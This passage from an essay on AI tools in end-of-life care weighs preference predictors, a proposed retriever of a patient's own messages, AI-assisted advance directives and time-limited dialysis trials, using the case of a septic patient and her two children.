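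The experiment also favored the design because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A hospital's system would have to rely on its own uncertainty to select which predictions to hide, and models are sometimes wrong when they appear certain. Nobody has the correct answers needed to tune such a system for preference predictions.

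Ruth and Martin could also misread a blank. If the tool gave no prediction of their mother's wishes, Martin might conclude that she had no firm view, when in fact the tool had too little data about her. A clinician would need to explain why the prediction is missing and what the family can do instead. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the blanks led to too little treatment. That would be the more dangerous mistake for Mrs Hallam too, but a family with no diagnosis to make might react quite differently.

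### The patient's own words

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search a patient's emails, messages and posts and return what she wrote word for word, with the date, the recipient and a link to the original. It would not predict anything. The intensivist would still have the prognosis to explain, but she would handle the question of Mrs Hallam's wishes differently:

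> "About nine in ten patients this ill die in hospital, even with dialysis. I have no prediction of what your mother would choose. With your permission, we searched her messages and found two that may matter. In 2022 she told a friend that her neighbour's life on dialysis was no way to live. In 2018, during her cancer treatment, she wrote to Martin that she would try anything that got her home. Here are both messages in full. What do you make of them?"

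Nothing happens if Ruth and Martin stay silent, and they can discuss what a percentage would have hidden. They can see that the first message is about years of dialysis and that the second is older. Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, whose church taught that withdrawing life support is a sin. Alice repeated this view to her family for years but recently told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it. A P4 would probably reproduce the opinion she expressed most often. The retriever would show both opinions, and her relatives could see which came later and whom she was talking to.

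The search matches passages by meaning rather than by keyword. Software divides the patient's writing into passages and converts each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. A language model turns the clinical question into two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage". The software converts these statements into vectors too and returns the passages closest to each.

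Because the software returns the closest passages for each side, a patient who refused treatment in forty messages and hesitated in two could appear evenly divided. Showing how many relevant passages the search found on each side would help. Sorting the passages also requires interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might refuse life support, although registration concerns what should happen after death. A tired relative may accept this classification without questioning it.

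Quotations can also be too persuasive, as they were for the dermatologists who thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer. A search can miss the most important message, and it could not find Mrs Hallam's remark to Ruth about the neighbour if she only said it aloud. Searching also invades privacy more than a P4 does. It could show the children evidence of an affair, or what a friend confided to their mother. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. That would protect the patient and her friends, but the reviewer would decide which evidence the family sees.

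Marchegiani accepts that conflicting statements may leave a family undecided and that a P4's single answer could be easier on them. In this account, the retriever is meant to put the family in the best position to decide, not to take the burden away. It might still relieve some surrogates more than a percentage would. If the search found one clear and recent refusal, Ruth could feel that she was passing on her mother's decision. Nobody has built the retriever and tested it with families, so both effects are guesses.

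### Asking the patient years earlier

Funer and Hempeler would put more of the effort into the time when the patient can still answer. They give two reasons for ranking a written directive above even a very accurate prediction. A directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed, and it is also an act by which the patient makes a decision and authorises others to carry it out. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A P4's estimate of what Mrs Hallam would have decided is therefore no substitute for a decision made by her.

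AI could help people write such directives. Chatbots can explain treatments in simpler language, and software can point out contradictions in a draft. In an app called DiAD, users imagine future states of health and record what they would accept. To prompt users' own thinking, a "resuscitation decision algorithm" shows them what share of people like them would choose resuscitation if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30%. Participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops imagined their AI agent drawing out their preferences, teaching them about scenarios or defending their wishes in a family dispute. Some could imagine it acting as their proxy if a human approved its decisions.

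A prediction is especially useful at this stage because the patient, the only person who knows the answer, can correct it. If, at 70, Mrs Hallam had seen a tool's prediction that she would probably refuse dialysis, she could have said that she would accept it for a month but not for the rest of her life.

The evidence is more about the planning itself than its effect on later decisions. Funer and Hempeler cite a review which found that users were satisfied with web-based programmes, and that the programmes improved users' knowledge and led more of them to document their wishes. Another review found that American planning apps were limited in quality and scope. Funer and Hempeler concede that many planning programmes have attracted few people, and that software cannot remove the taboo on talking about death.

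Funer and Hempeler warn that AI may also spoil a directive by steering people towards particular wordings, making hard trade-offs look simple or inventing medical facts. Such errors would do more harm in a directive than in a P4's output, because the patient would have signed the directive and her children would have less reason to question it. A doctor could catch some of these mistakes by going through the draft with the patient, but that would take up time the software was meant to save.

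### A trial of dialysis

It is too late to do any of this for Mrs Hallam, but her doctors can still avoid treating the 90% forecast as final by starting dialysis for a limited period and watching what happens. This is a time-limited trial, which Alonso and colleagues define as a binding agreement between the team and the patient or legal representative on a course of treatment for a set time. The team first explains the prognosis. Then they and the patient or representative establish which limitations the patient would accept, choose concrete signs of success and failure, set a review date, and agree which treatments to give and which to leave out. At the review, they may keep or change the goal.

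The recommendations are for brain injury, where a first trial might last 72 hours and later ones six to eight weeks or six months. For Mrs Hallam's sepsis, the team might propose five days. Success could mean she needs less help from the ventilator and from drugs that support her blood pressure, and failure could mean another organ stops working. If waking up is one of the signs, the doctors must allow for sedatives still in her body, as Alonso and colleagues point out.

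An invented calculation shows what the family could learn. Suppose that 80% of patients who will eventually survive improve within five days, and so do 20% of those who will die. Among 100 patients like Mrs Hallam, the results depend on whether the forecast was right:

| | True risk of death is 90% | True risk of death is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who improve within five days | 26 | 44 |
| Survivors among those who improve | 8 of 26 (31%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
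| Survivors among those who do not improve | 2 of 74 (3%) | 8 of 56 (14%) |

If the forecast is right and Mrs Hallam improves, her chance of survival triples. If she does not improve, it falls to about 3%, and stopping becomes easier to justify. But if her true risk of death was 60% all along, a failed trial leaves her with a 14% chance of survival, higher than the 10% the children started with. They would not know this, because they would be combining the trial's result with a forecast that was too pessimistic.

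It takes many patients' trials to show whether the model is wrong. If a hospital expected about 26 of every 100 such patients to improve and 44 did, it would have good reason to distrust the forecast. It would learn this before anyone had stopped treatment, so withdrawal could not hide the error as it does in ordinary records.

For Ruth and Martin, a trial replaces one choice between dialysis and death with two smaller ones and gives them five days to talk. They may find the second choice harder, because stopping a treatment that is keeping their mother alive can feel more like causing her death than never starting it would. Agreeing on the signs of failure in advance should help, as long as they can still change the agreement. Alonso and colleagues note that a surrogate's idea of what the patient would want can change over time, and they recommend an ethics consultation when the family and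 the team cannot agree.

A trial of dialysis may also go against Mrs Hallam's wishes, which the prognosis does not take into account. If the preference prediction is well calibrated, there is a 90% chance that she would refuse dialysis in her present condition. Martin might reply that the prediction does not cover such a short treatment. Before starting, the intensivist should ask both children whether their mother would have accepted a short trial that the doctors had promised to review. If the family wants a prediction on that question, the intensivist should run the preference predictor again.
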